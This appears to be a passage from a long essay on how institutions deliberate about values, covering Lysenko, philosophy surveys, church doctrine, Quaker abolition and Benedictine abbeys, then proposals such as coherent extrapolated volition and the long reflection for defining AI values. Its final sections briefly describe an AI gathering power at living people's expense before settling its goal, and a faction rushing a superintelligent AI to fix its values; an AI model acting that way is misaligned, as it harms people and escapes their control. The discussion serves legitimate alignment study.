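In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited the report himself, according to the historian Kirill Rossianov, who studied the draft. Next to a claim that all science reflects class interests, Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" and asked about mathematics. After Lysenko's announcement, several geneticists recanted at the meeting. Soviet universities then stopped teaching genetics, and many geneticists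 lost their jobs.

Lysenko's methods didn't deliver the harvests he had promised, but he and his allies ran the institutes that would normally have tested them, so correction was slow. He kept official support under Khrushchev and lost his institute only in 1965, after Khrushchev fell. Soviet physicists, whom the government needed for its nuclear weapons and couldn't easily silence, had helped weaken him. Igor Kurchatov's atomic institute gave geneticists somewhere to work, and in 1964 Andrei Sakharov spoke against the election of one of Lysenko's allies to the Academy of Sciences.

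Geneticists in other countries had kept working and worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, which gave Soviet biologists an independent result to compare with their own. In the drug trials, the regulator held a record that the companies couldn't edit. Both captures were eventually exposed because neither the Communist Party nor the companies controlled all the evidence.

### What philosophers believe

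The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed their colleagues through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. In 2009 they received answers from 931 philosophers at leading departments, almost half of those they asked. In 2020 they asked many more departments and received 1,785 answers. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned toward the most popular view on each question:

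| Question | Most popular view | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world we can know about? | Yes | 82% | 80% |
| Does God exist? | No | 73% | 67% |
| Should one divert the trolley to kill one person and save five? | Yes | 68% | 63% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes | 59% | 59% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 57% | 52% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes | 56% | 62% |

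The only real consensus in the table is that the world exists. On the main theories of ethics, 26 per cent of the 2009 respondents favoured deontology, which emphasises duties and rights, 24 per cent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 18 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Two philosophers picked at random would have favoured the same one of these three theories about 16 per cent of the time. In 2020 respondents could choose more than one theory, and between 31 and 37 per cent chose each of the three.

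The two columns cover different sets of departments, so small differences between them may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers of people who took part both times, and found mostly modest net shifts. This could mean that few people changed their minds, or that similar numbers changed in opposite directions. Either way, 11 years of professional argument did not bring them much closer to agreement.

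Philosophers agree more on practical questions. In 2020, 82 per cent thought abortion in the first three months was permissible, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment was not. Most academics in these departments are politically liberal, and many of them probably held both opinions before they studied any philosophy, so the agreement may not show that people who disagree about theory still converge on what to do.

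About 72 per cent of the specialists in the philosophy of religion who answered the 2009 survey accepted or leaned toward belief in God, compared with 15 per cent of all respondents. It seems more likely that believers are keener to specialise in the subject than that specialists believe because they know the best arguments. If so, the specialists' majority view mostly reflects what they believed before they specialised.

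### Whether training protects philosophers from order effects

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers, who spend years comparing moral cases, are less affected than other people by the order in which they hear them. They gave philosophers, other academics and people outside universities pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. One pair involved diverting a trolley and pushing a man in front of it. People who had just considered the push tended to judge the diversion more harshly.

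The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. After a few minutes with a questionnaire, the philosophers showed an effect similar to the one in the simulations of reflective equilibrium, where the order of cases helped determine where reasoners ended up.

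In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more time to think would make philosophers' judgments less sensitive to the order and wording of moral dilemmas. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of each case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very dilemmas, or already had a settled opinion about them, were no less affected than the rest.

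Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022) found slightly more encouraging results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists were still vulnerable to some of them but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases.

All these people answered alone, without the critics they need according to the argumentative theory of reasoning. If a philosopher's argument depends on the order of her examples, a reviewer will probably point that out. Such criticism may explain why philosophers are good at eliminating bad arguments. But if it also removed the effects of their starting points, their views on the main questions would probably be converging faster than the surveys suggest.

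### Which of the two moral reflection resembles

People who expect moral reflection to resemble science can say that it has barely begun. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that religious belief had held back free moral reasoning for most of history, and that very few people had ever worked on non-religious ethics full time. Climate scientists needed 42 years, thousands of papers and satellite data to halve the likely range for climate sensitivity. By that standard, a few hundred ethicists working for a few decades have had little opportunity to reach agreement.

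Moral reflection can also be checked against some evidence, and not only on the factual parts of moral disputes. When people treat others badly, the victims usually object, and their objections may be evidence of a moral mistake, much as the misplaced aircraft gave engineers evidence about the speed of light.

The comparison with philosophy seems stronger if we consider a moral mistake that everybody makes. When physicists had the wrong speed of light, radar distances came out wrong whatever they thought. But a victim's objection can correct a moral mistake only if other people decide that it counts, and they are often wrong about exactly that. Slaveholders, for example, heard plenty of objections and dismissed them. Philosophers have also argued about free will for more than two thousand years, so a lack of time can't fully explain their disagreements.

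The question determines whether scientists or philosophers are the better comparison. Whether fish feel pain is a scientific question, but how much a fish's pain matters compared with a person's is more like the questions in the PhilPapers surveys. The record gives little reason to expect agreement on such questions within decades. Any agreement would need more checking than the physicists' agreement of 1941, because no measurement could expose an error in it the way radar exposed the physicists' error.

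## How religious institutions change their teaching over centuries

Religious institutions have deliberated about values longer than any others, and unlike philosophers, they have to reach rulings and live by them. Catholic bishops, Quaker meetings and Muslim jurists have kept records, followed set procedures and argued over who had the authority to settle disputes. A historian can look up what a church taught about moneylending in 1200, what it teaches now and who argued for the change.

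The record has gaps because most religions that died out left few documents, and the winners of a dispute usually wrote its history and sometimes burned the losers' books. Many believers also expect God to guide the process, and no historian can check whether he does.

### Three emperors and one creed

Around 318, Arius, a priest in Alexandria, taught that God the Father had created the Son, who was therefore divine only in a lesser sense. His bishop insisted that the Son had always existed and was fully God. The quarrel spread through the eastern churches, and in 325 the Roman emperor Constantine gathered roughly 250 to 320 bishops at Nicaea, in what is now Turkey.

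Constantine chose the site of the Council of Nicaea, paid for the bishops' travel and opened the meeting. According to Eusebius of Caesarea, who was there, he also urged the bishops to accept the phrase that the Son is "of one substance" with the Father. All but two signed, and Constantine exiled those two along with Arius. Within about ten years he had let Arius return and exiled Athanasius, by then bishop of Alexandria and Arius's fiercest opponent.

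Constantine's son Constantius wanted a vaguer creed than the one agreed at Nicaea. In 359 he called one council for the West at Rimini and another for the East at Seleucia, which kept his opponents apart. More than 400 bishops came to Rimini, and most voted to keep the creed of Nicaea. Constantius kept their envoys waiting until they signed a text that described the Son only as "like" the Father and banned the word "substance". His prefect Taurus then refused to let the other bishops go home until they signed too. Taurus became consul in 361, and the chronicler Sulpicius Severus reports that the emperor had promised him the post if he succeeded.

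The emperor Theodosius took the opposite side. In 380 he ordered his subjects to follow the bishops of Rome and Alexandria, who supported Nicaea. He removed the bishop of Constantinople, who didn't, and gave the city's churches to Nicaea's supporters. He waited until after this, in 381, to call about 150 eastern bishops to a council in the city. A group of 36 who denied the divinity of the Holy Spirit walked out, and the rest confirmed the creed of Nicaea.

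All three emperors got signatures for the creed they wanted, but changing beliefs was harder. Between 337 and 378 most Eastern emperors opposed or ignored the creed of Nicaea, yet it kept its supporters and gained others. Argument probably explains part of this. Many bishops had disliked the phrase "one substance" because it seemed to make the Father and the Son the same person. Basil of Caesarea and his allies answered them by distinguishing one divine substance from three persons, and many who had wanted a compromise came to accept the creed.

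The Goths' creed depended largely on when they converted. Their bishop Ulfila accepted the emperor Constantius's creed in 360, and many Goths became Christians while emperors still favoured it. The Visigoths kept it for more than two centuries and gave it up in 589, after their king did.

### Plural marriage and the United States government

The pressure that made the Mormon Church give up polygamy is much better documented. Church leaders had taught publicly since 1852 that God wanted some men to take several wives. Congress outlawed bigamy in the territories in 1862, and in the 1880s federal officials jailed more than a thousand men under a tougher law. In 1887 Congress dissolved the church as a legal corporation and ordered much of its property seized. The Supreme Court upheld both measures in May 1890. Four months later the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, publicly advised members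 to obey the marriage laws.

Wilford Woodruff, the Mormon president who announced the end of plural marriage in 1890, was open about his reasons. In 1891 he told members God had shown him that the government would take their temples and imprison their leaders if they continued the practice. Nobody had refuted the old arguments for plural marriage. Federal officials had made continuing it ruinous, which was as effective as choosing the church's leaders or writing their agenda would have been.

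Some leaders kept approving plural marriages in private until a firmer ban in 1904, and a few groups broke away to continue the practice. Most later members grew up with the new rule, and in a 2011 Pew survey, 86 per cent of American Mormons called polygamy morally wrong. Their conviction is presumably sincere, so nobody could tell from the survey alone that the change began with a threat.

### The Quakers and slavery

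The Quakers turned against slavery with far less outside pressure. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their local meeting a written protest. They compared Christian slaveholders with the Turks who captured Europeans at sea, and argued that people who buy stolen men are no better than those who steal them. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to a regional meeting. The regional meeting passed it to the yearly meeting, which declined to rule.

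| Year | What the yearly meeting did |
|---|---|
| 1696 | Advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves |
| 1754 | Published a letter against buying and keeping slaves |
| 1758 | Barred members who bought or sold slaves from its business meetings, and sent visitors to persuade slaveholders |
| 1774 | Began to expel members who bought or sold slaves |
| 1776 | Began to expel members who refused to free their slaves |

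In Quaker meetings, a clerk judges the "sense of the meeting" instead of counting votes, so determined objectors can delay a decision for years. Many of those who opposed action against slavery owned slaves. The historian Jean Soderlund found that slaveholders were common among the yearly meeting's early leaders but rare by the late 1750s. Defenders of slavery said that the Bible allowed it, that freed people couldn't support themselves and that forcing the issue would split the Society. When John Woolman, a tailor and travelling preacher, visited Virginia in 1757, slaveholders told him that Africans were better off as slaves than amid the wars at home. He replied that the slave trade encouraged those wars.

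The leaders also controlled what members could publish. Benjamin Lay printed an attack on slaveholders without the approval of the Quaker committee that oversaw publications, and the yearly meeting disowned him. In 1738 he had also splashed people at the meeting with red berry juice in protest. By 1754 reformers had joined the committee, and it approved an essay by Woolman against slavery.

The Germantown protesters had already made some of the best arguments against slavery in 1688, so the 88-year delay before the Quaker ban on slaveholding can't have been mostly a search for better ones. By the time of the ban, younger leaders had replaced the slaveholding ones, and a frontier war in the 1750s had convinced many Quakers that God was punishing them. Even so, this is one of the best examples of moral change by deliberation, because no government demanded the ban and the members who obeyed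 it lost a good deal of money.

Other American Quaker meetings adopted similar bans over the next decade or so, but they exchanged letters and preachers with Philadelphia, so they didn't reach their decisions independently. The Methodists' American conference ordered members to free their slaves in December 1784, but suspended the order within about six months after southern members protested. The Methodists were recruiting quickly among slaveholders, whereas the Quakers were willing to lose members.

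### Moneylending, heresy and executions

The Catholic Church has a stronger central authority and a longer written record. In *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine* (1999), the American judge and historian John T. Noonan traced how several of its moral teachings changed.

In the twelfth century popes and councils condemned usury, meaning any profit on a loan. When Bernardino of Siena preached against it in 1425, people told him that the city couldn't exist without it. In the sixteenth century some theologians found a way round the ban. An investor could lawfully put 100 florins into a merchant's business and share the profits. If the merchant also insured the investor against loss and swapped his uncertain share for a fixed 5 florins a year, the investor had in effect made a loan at 5 per cent. Popes rejected such devices, but the theologians' view prevailed. Benedict XIV repeated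 the old rule in 1745, but by then its many exceptions left little to enforce. In the nineteenth century Rome told priests not to trouble people who confessed to earning interest.

Teaching on heresy changed more abruptly. Medieval and later theologians held that rulers should punish heretics, by death if necessary, and Pope Leo X condemned Martin Luther's claim that burning them was against the will of the Spirit. In 1948 the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued that the state had no duty in principle to repress heresy, and his superiors eventually forbade him to write on the subject. The Second Vatican Council then debated the question for four years. 224 bishops voted against a draft declaration of religious freedom in September 1965. In December only 70 opposed the final text and 2,308 supported it, though some of those supporters may have been unwilling to resist a document the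 pope was about to approve.

Popes came to oppose the death penalty in stages. For centuries they had used it in their own territories. In 1995 John Paul II wrote that society very rarely, if ever, needed it. In 2018 Pope Francis changed the Catechism, the church's official summary of its teaching, to call the death penalty "inadmissible". The Vatican presented this as a development that did not contradict earlier teaching, but dozens of Catholic scholars and priests publicly disagreed.

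Noonan thinks experience drove these changes, and asks whose experience counted. Merchants, bankers and missionaries could explain their difficulties to sympathetic theologians. Slaves and condemned prisoners had no such access, and their advocates, such as the Quakers and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria, were mostly outside the institutional church. Popes had long condemned particular cases of enslavement, but Noonan (1999), in the magazine *America*, dates the first general papal condemnation of slavery to after Brazil abolished it in 1888. On religious freedom, bishops who had lived under Nazi or Soviet rule knew persecution, and American bishops could point to a church that had flourished without state support.

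In *Development or Reversal?*, a First Things review of a later book by Noonan, Cardinal Avery Dulles denies that any of these teachings was reversed. He argues that the church still condemns exorbitant interest, and that the nineteenth-century popes who attacked religious freedom were resisting governments that wanted to seize church schools and appoint bishops. His argument works fairly well for usury, since a loan to a starving farmer differs from an investment in a shipping company. It is weaker on heresy, because his claim that the church has always opposed forcing people's consciences in matters of faith is hard to reconcile with Leo X's defence of burning heretics.

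Part of the dispute is about what counts as a change. *A Response to John T. Noonan, Jr* (1999), by one of his former law clerks, distinguishes between changes in what people may do, the reasons for the rule, and official pronouncements. The change on religious freedom affected conduct the most, because the church came to forbid what it had once required. The change on usury was the hardest to reconcile with past pronouncements, because popes and three general councils had condemned the practice.

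### Newman's seven tests

In 1845, when he was an Anglican about to become a Catholic, John Henry Newman tried to show that the changes in Catholic doctrine since the first century were growth and not decay. He proposed seven tests for telling the two apart, which he later called "notes" and revised in *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* (1878). The table applies them to the 1965 declaration of religious freedom.

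| Newman's test | For a true development | For a corruption |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the same type, as a young bird doesn't grow into a fish | The church still claimed to teach the one true faith | The church had long expected rulers to suppress heresy |
| It keeps the same principles | Faith must be free | Error has no rights |
| It can absorb outside ideas and remain itself | It learned from American experience | It gave in to secular liberalism |
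| It follows logically from what came before | Human dignity requires freedom | Thomas Aquinas defended executing relapsed heretics |
| Early hints anticipate it | Lactantius condemned religious persecution in the fourth century | Augustine defended beating heretics back into the church |
| It protects earlier teaching | The council kept the duty to honour the true religion | Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre said that it made the old teaching false |
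| It lasts and stays vigorous | It has lasted for 60 years | The teaching it replaced lasted for about 1,500 |

A determined advocate can argue for either side, an objection the theologian David Bentley Hart makes in general terms. Patheos' *The Disruption of Development* summarises his point: if the Arians had won, an Arian Newman could have used the same tests to prove them right. Van Driel's (2023) review of Hart's *Tradition and Apocalypse* explains that Hart regards Arius as the conservative and the supporters of Nicaea as the innovators.

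Church Life Journal's *John Henry Newman and the Possibility of Doctrinal Corruption* defends Newman by arguing that he promised only a reasonable case, not proof, and that a flat contradiction of solemn doctrine would still count as corruption. But the Catholic bishops of England and Wales concede in *Development of Doctrine* that none of his seven tests for telling development from corruption is conclusive. The tests also measure faithfulness to an original idea, not truth, and Newman himself judged that Lutheranism had developed quite faithfully into unbelief.

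Nobody could have relied on Newman's tests in advance. He writes that people develop an idea step by step without seeing where it will lead, and that the logic of the whole becomes a test only afterwards. How long a teaching lasts is also known only afterwards. Newman distrusted people's first reactions too, because St Peter would have been shocked to hear that he could eat unclean animals. A bishop looking for early hints of religious freedom in 1948 would have found Augustine's defence of coercion as easily as Lactantius's case against it.

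Newman also had to judge a live moral question, although, as Noonan points out, he hadn't designed the tests for moral teaching. In 1863 a friend asked him to comment on a lecture that called slavery intrinsically evil. According to First Things, Newman said that he would like to see slavery end but couldn't go that far, because St Paul would then have had to order Philemon to free his slaves at once. In 1993 John Paul II included slavery in a list of intrinsic evils. (Dulles doubts that the pope meant this to cover every form of servitude.)

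Noonan did better with the death penalty, which he described in 1999 as close to being morally condemned. But John Paul II had nearly condemned it already, so Noonan was extending an existing trend only slightly. The former law clerk's *Response* is more cautious and holds that nobody can know beforehand which of the church's changeable teachings will change.

In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine*, Newman argued that people left to themselves would agree one day and split the next. He didn't expect tests of whether a doctrinal change was genuine to be enough to keep believers together, so he argued that Christianity needed an infallible authority to settle disputes. But if one authority decides which changes are genuine, anyone who captures it can approve their own changes.

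### Living with disagreement

Sunni jurists have disagreed for more than a thousand years without dividing into separate religions, even though Sunni Muslims have no pope. Four schools of law survive, each named after a scholar of the eighth or ninth century: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. They differ on practical questions. For example, Hanafi jurists traditionally let an adult woman contract her own marriage, whereas the other three schools require a male guardian to do it for her.

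Muslim jurists came to accept disagreement among scholars by separating what scripture settles beyond doubt from what a scholar can only judge probable. On probable matters, they held that a qualified scholar who made an honest effort did nothing wrong by reaching a different answer. They often cited a saying of Muhammad that a judge who tries hard earns two rewards if he is right and one if he is wrong.

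Muslim rulers failed to impose a single view. From 833 the caliph al-Ma'mun and his successors interrogated scholars to make them agree that God had created the Qur'an. Ahmad ibn Hanbal went to prison rather than give in, and the caliphs abandoned the campaign around 850. In 1265 Sultan Baybars of Egypt instead appointed a chief judge from each of the four Sunni schools of law.

The Sunni schools of law did not always tolerate one another. Followers of rival schools fought in the streets of Baghdad and Nishapur, and several early schools died out. The tolerance that did develop rarely extended to Shia Muslims. Jurists came to share a rule for disagreeing, but the schools did not converge. Most Turks are Hanafi, most Moroccans Maliki and most Indonesians Shafi'i, so even after twelve centuries of skilled argument, a Muslim's school depends largely on where he or she was born. This is strong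 evidence of path dependence.

Early Protestants lacked such a rule. In 1529 Martin Luther and the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli met at Marburg to try to unite their movements. They agreed on 14 of 15 articles and on most of the last, but not on whether Christ's body is physically present in the bread of communion. Luther refused to accept Zwingli as a brother, and their followers formed separate churches. Newman, who was not a neutral observer, saw "an interminable division" in the English sects. The often-quoted figure of more than 40,000 Christian denominations exaggerates the problem, because it includes non-Protestants and counts a church once for every country it is in.

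Luther treated the disputed article as essential to the faith, whereas a Hanafi judge could think a Maliki judge mistaken about marriage and still regard him as a good Muslim. Founding a new church was also easier than becoming a judge, which required a ruler's appointment. In 1973, 444 years after Marburg, many of Europe's Lutheran and Reformed churches agreed to share communion despite their remaining differences.

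### How Benedictine abbeys lasted

A monastery has the narrower task of keeping one community faithful to its founder's purpose. Benedictine monks follow the Rule that St Benedict wrote in the sixth century. In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008) studied all 133 Benedictine abbeys for men that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They excluded temporary closures and the years before 1000, and counted refounded abbeys separately, which gave 150 cases with an average life of 463 years.

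| What happened | Share of abbeys |
|---|---|
| Outsiders closed it, or disaster did | 53% |
| Still open in 2008 | 17% |
| Mismanagement | 13% |
| Loss of control, including hostile takeovers | 7% |
| Became a collegiate church, where members could own property | 6% |
| Closed voluntarily | 4% |

Rost and colleagues attribute at most 26 per cent of the outcomes to internal abuse, meaning mismanagement, loss of control and the changes to collegiate churches. They credit several safeguards for keeping the figure so low. A newcomer lives in the abbey for a few months, spends a year on probation and takes temporary vows for three years before the monks decide whether to admit him for life. The monks elect the abbot, vote on major decisions and choose some of the members of his council. Every four or five years, monks from other abbeys inspect the abbey, checking its accounts and interviewing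 its monks about discipline, personal relations and any abuse of authority.

The 26 per cent figure understates the risk of internal failure, because an abbey that outsiders closed in 1803 could not fail from within later. The 150 abbeys lasted about 69,000 years in total and had 40 internal failures, or roughly one for every 1,700 years of an abbey's existence. At that rate, about 44 per cent would have failed from within over 1,000 years if outsiders had not closed any first. The study had no comparison group without the safeguards, and the researchers acknowledge that wealth and bad reputations may have encouraged some of the outside closures.

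The researchers measure good governance by how long an abbey survived and why it closed, but an abbey could survive for centuries while its monks lived in luxury, as they note some abbots and monks did. Newman took the stricter view that monks who neglect their Rule lose their claim to the buildings.

Even devout monks disagreed about what the Rule required. In the seventeenth century Armand de Rancé, the abbot of La Trappe, argued that monks should work with their hands, while the Benedictine historian Jean Mabillon defended a life of scholarship. Newman sided with the scholars, partly because one of the first monastic founders had required a library in every house. Both kinds of monastery lasted for generations, so their survival doesn't show which was more faithful to the Rule. When Bavaria dissolved its abbeys in 1803, officials closed both strict and lax ones.

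## Proposals to define AI values by extended human deliberation

Anyone who builds a very powerful AI system has to decide what it should aim for, and today's best answer may look as bad in a few centuries as burning heretics does now. Some people have therefore proposed replacing a list of values with an idealization procedure, in which the AI system aims for whatever people would want after far more thought. The proposals differ in who does the thinking, how long it takes and whether it actually happens or is only hypothetical.

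### Coherent extrapolated volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend would see that Fred really wants box B. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should help all of humanity in this way. He co-founded the AI safety group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

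The AI would start with a model of each living person's mind. It would then predict what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The last condition would matter if, for example, Fred had decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve is dangerous, but the model shows that Fred actually hates Steve, believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to outgrow it. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the murder, so the AI wouldn't count it as something he wants. The AI would also predict how people would influence one another as they matured, since people don't mature in isolation.

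Some of these predictions would be doubtful. Yudkowsky calls a prediction spread out if Fred might end up wanting any of several things, muddled if Fred would complain whichever one he got, and distant if the prediction would be hard to explain to Fred as he is now.

The AI would act where people's predicted wishes agree, but not by simple majority vote. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity could block a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to do it, especially when the prediction is distant. If our remote future selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI would leave the options open and wait. If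 the predictions were too chaotic to use, it would call a programmer or shut down.

Within two days Yudkowsky had changed his mind about part of this, and he left the correction in the published essay. He decided that the procedure's main job was to find out what humanity would want to replace it with, such as a constitution or a different AI. If the blocking rules applied at that stage, people might never agree enough to replace the programmers' first design. So a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite everything without compromise.

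That leaves minorities unprotected. Suppose 80 per cent of humanity were still selfish after extrapolation. They might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since this would harm none of the voters, or vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility". He refuses to rule it out with a bill of rights because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

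What he offers instead is an off switch. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and say yes or no. After a no they could try another design, but three tries should be the limit, because every extra try gives them more say over the future. (Picking one outcome from three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.)

### One imaginary thinker

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal of this general kind precisely. Paul Christiano is an AI alignment researcher, and "indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find its values instead of what they are. *Indirect decision theory* contains a short version of the idea, in which the value of a possible world w is

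U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

and the AI picks the action with the highest expected U.

The 2012 definition starts with data from one person's brain and describes a simulation of that person in an environment with unlimited computing power. There she can make herself comfortable, create a community of other simulated people and think for as long as she needs. The process eventually produces a number, which the real AI tries to maximize.

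Nobody has to run the simulation. People can be fairly sure that the simulated thinker wouldn't approve of torture, and an equally intelligent AI could presumably work that out too. Critics doubted that it could do so from the mathematical definition alone, since a page of brain data contains no explicit reference to torture. Until the AI worked out what the thinker would approve of, it might gather power at the expense of living people.

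Another worry is that the thinker has to choose her surroundings, companions and methods from scratch, and each choice may shape the next. She might create attractive companions and never address the question. She would also realise that she was hypothetical, which could change her opinion of what hypothetical people are owed. Christiano thought the definition was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

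### The long reflection

In the long reflection, real people do the thinking. Its best-known advocates are MacAskill and Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects many of their descriptions of it.

Under MacAskill's proposal, humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Keeping the total risk below 1 per cent over 10,000 years would require a yearly risk below about one in a million. Humanity would then avoid irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies, until it had a much better idea of what is valuable. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of experience, but people would make the moral judgments, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell even obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

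Proposals differ widely on how long the deliberation should last. Ord suggests centuries or more. MacAskill has suggested 10,000 years, with perhaps 10 billion people taking part, and in another interview "a million years or something". He doesn't think this is long, given how much time is left. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and 10,000 years is the same fraction of that as seven hours is of an 80-year life.

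MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with this much time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists, and they could compromise by devoting part of civilisation to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. Ord wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects who happens to hold power. He wouldn't make everyone wait for a complete answer, but people would need enough confidence in their broad aim before each irreversible step.

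### Which parts of the human record apply

| Proposal | Agreement within a run | Convergence across runs | Stability | Freedom from capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | Essential, since the AI acts on shared wishes | Needed, or the programmers' design decides the answer | Needed until humanity replaces the procedure | By the programmers or the Last Judge |
| Indirect normativity | Not needed with a single thinker | Needed, or the choice of thinker decides the answer | Essential over a very long simulated life | By the AI or whoever picks the thinker |
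| Long reflection | Helpful, but people could compromise | Hoped for, but there is only one run | Essential for centuries or more | By anyone, for centuries or more |

Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different end points, each of them best by its own standard. His response is "okay. Whatever", provided that people end up somewhere nice. He acknowledges that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect the result. But if one acceptable design would protect animals and another wouldn't, such a trivial event could have serious consequences.

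Many of the recorded failures of human deliberation come from limits that simulated or enhanced people might not have. They needn't get tired, as the council members in East Belgium did, or lose most of what they gained from a weekend's discussion within ten months. Simulated people could also repeat a long deliberation thousands of times to test whether the runs converge, as Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine.

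Other failures would occur even without human weakness. Freivogel's simulated reasoners never got tired or showed off, but most pairs with different starting points still reached different conclusions, though they couldn't talk to each other. British Columbia's rule against a larger legislature would have constrained an assembly however able its members were. The designer of a simulated deliberation would also have more control than any organiser of a real one, because the designer could set the members' memories as well as their reading list.

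Yudkowsky hopes that humanity as a whole will be easier to predict than any one person. For example, the AI might be 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something after extrapolation. But its errors about individuals wouldn't be independent, because in this procedure people grow up together and influence one another. A single early accident could shift everyone's views. Extrapolating all of humanity therefore counts as only one run of the process, just as one citizens' assembly does, however many people take part.

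The human record applies most directly to the long reflection, which would take place in human institutions. The Benedictine abbeys far outlasted most constitutions, but at their rate of internal failure, a single institution would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years without one. A long reflection could have many institutions, so that those still working well could correct or replace the rest. It could also keep a few communities apart for some centuries and then compare their conclusions, though people might find it hard not to look early.

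### Objections to the long reflection

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that the long reflection is a terrible idea. Many small, harmless choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to undo. Preventing that for centuries would take much more coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks only a world government could achieve it. People would also get used to a static world of moral discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required the consent of 90 per cent of people, a little over 10 per cent could keep it going for ever.

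When a reader raised a similar worry, MichaelA replied that people would have to avoid only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. Ord likewise expects life and progress in most areas to continue, and compares the period to the Renaissance. Hanson answers this kind of reply by arguing that irreversibility is a matter of degree, since with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. The rule would therefore forbid a great many things or hardly any, depending on where people drew the line.

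Other defenders say the alternatives are worse because, without a pause, humanity might lose control of AI, or competition might push people's descendants into lives that contain little of what people value now. Hanson has described such a competitive future, run by emulated human brains, and he thinks it would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what would count as a loss.

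Felix Stocker objected on behalf of the people who would have to live through the reflection. They might not be allowed to alter their own minds, for example, and the benefit would go to descendants they would never meet. Laws already restrict people for the sake of later generations, but rarely for 10,000 years.

To keep humanity's options open, somebody has to stop people from closing them, and the rules for doing so could fix certain values before the reflection has begun. Ord sees this tension and would accept a few early constraints to avoid much larger ones. He suggests making drastic choices slow or requiring a large supermajority for them, as many constitutions do. He wouldn't make even human extinction strictly impossible, in case people someday came to think it was for the best.

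A low threshold lets a temporary majority end the reflection early, while a high one gives a minority Hanson's veto. A fixed end date would avoid both problems, but nobody knows how long the reflection needs to last. It could instead end when new arguments no longer change people's minds, with an agreed way of dividing resources if they still disagree. But people also stop changing their minds, or at least stop saying so, when dissent becomes dangerous.

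The cryptographer Wei Dai worries that a movement like China's Cultural Revolution could spread during a long reflection, when people already knew how to build a superintelligent AI but were holding back. In the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's followers persecuted teachers, officials and anyone else they accused of the wrong views. Followers of a similar movement would be tempted to build a superintelligent AI as soon as possible and give it their values, even if that made an accident more likely.

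One person replied that such movements burn out and longer trends resume. Dai answered that this wouldn't help if the movement had already built its AI, and that new technology might stop the next movement from burning out. The other person accepted that this was an important concern. Soviet genetics recovered partly because geneticists in other countries had kept working, but a worldwide movement with a superintelligent AI would leave no country outside it. Even if such a movement arose only once every thousand years, a 10,000-year reflection would have to survive about ten of them.

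Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that leaving moral questions to later generations works if careful, modest people control the future, but that in that case humanity has already avoided most of the bad outcomes. He thinks most future suffering would come from events that pass a point of no return before such people have any control. If so, planning for a long reflection does nothing to prevent most of that suffering.

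### Whether people would accept the answer

A procedure might need public support even when it rules against a large part of the public. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports a 2022 survey of roughly 1,000 American online workers about seven ways to settle moral disagreements, including democracy, debate between well-intentioned experts, and long thought.

The workers disagreed strongly about particular issues, and more than 80 per cent thought they were unlikely to change their minds on moral questions in the next ten years. Yet on average they favoured most of the procedures. Support rose when they imagined a future society whose members were all well-meaning and cleverer than the cleverest people today. It fell when they had to assume that the procedure would contradict their own view of abortion, but six of the seven procedures still had more support than opposition.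 (The exception was asking friends and family.)

People tend to agree with survey statements, and these respondents also expected most procedures to produce results closer to their own views. Those who expected this more strongly were somewhat more likely to approve, but the link was too weak to explain all of the support. Respondents also lost nothing by accepting a hypothetical result that went against them.

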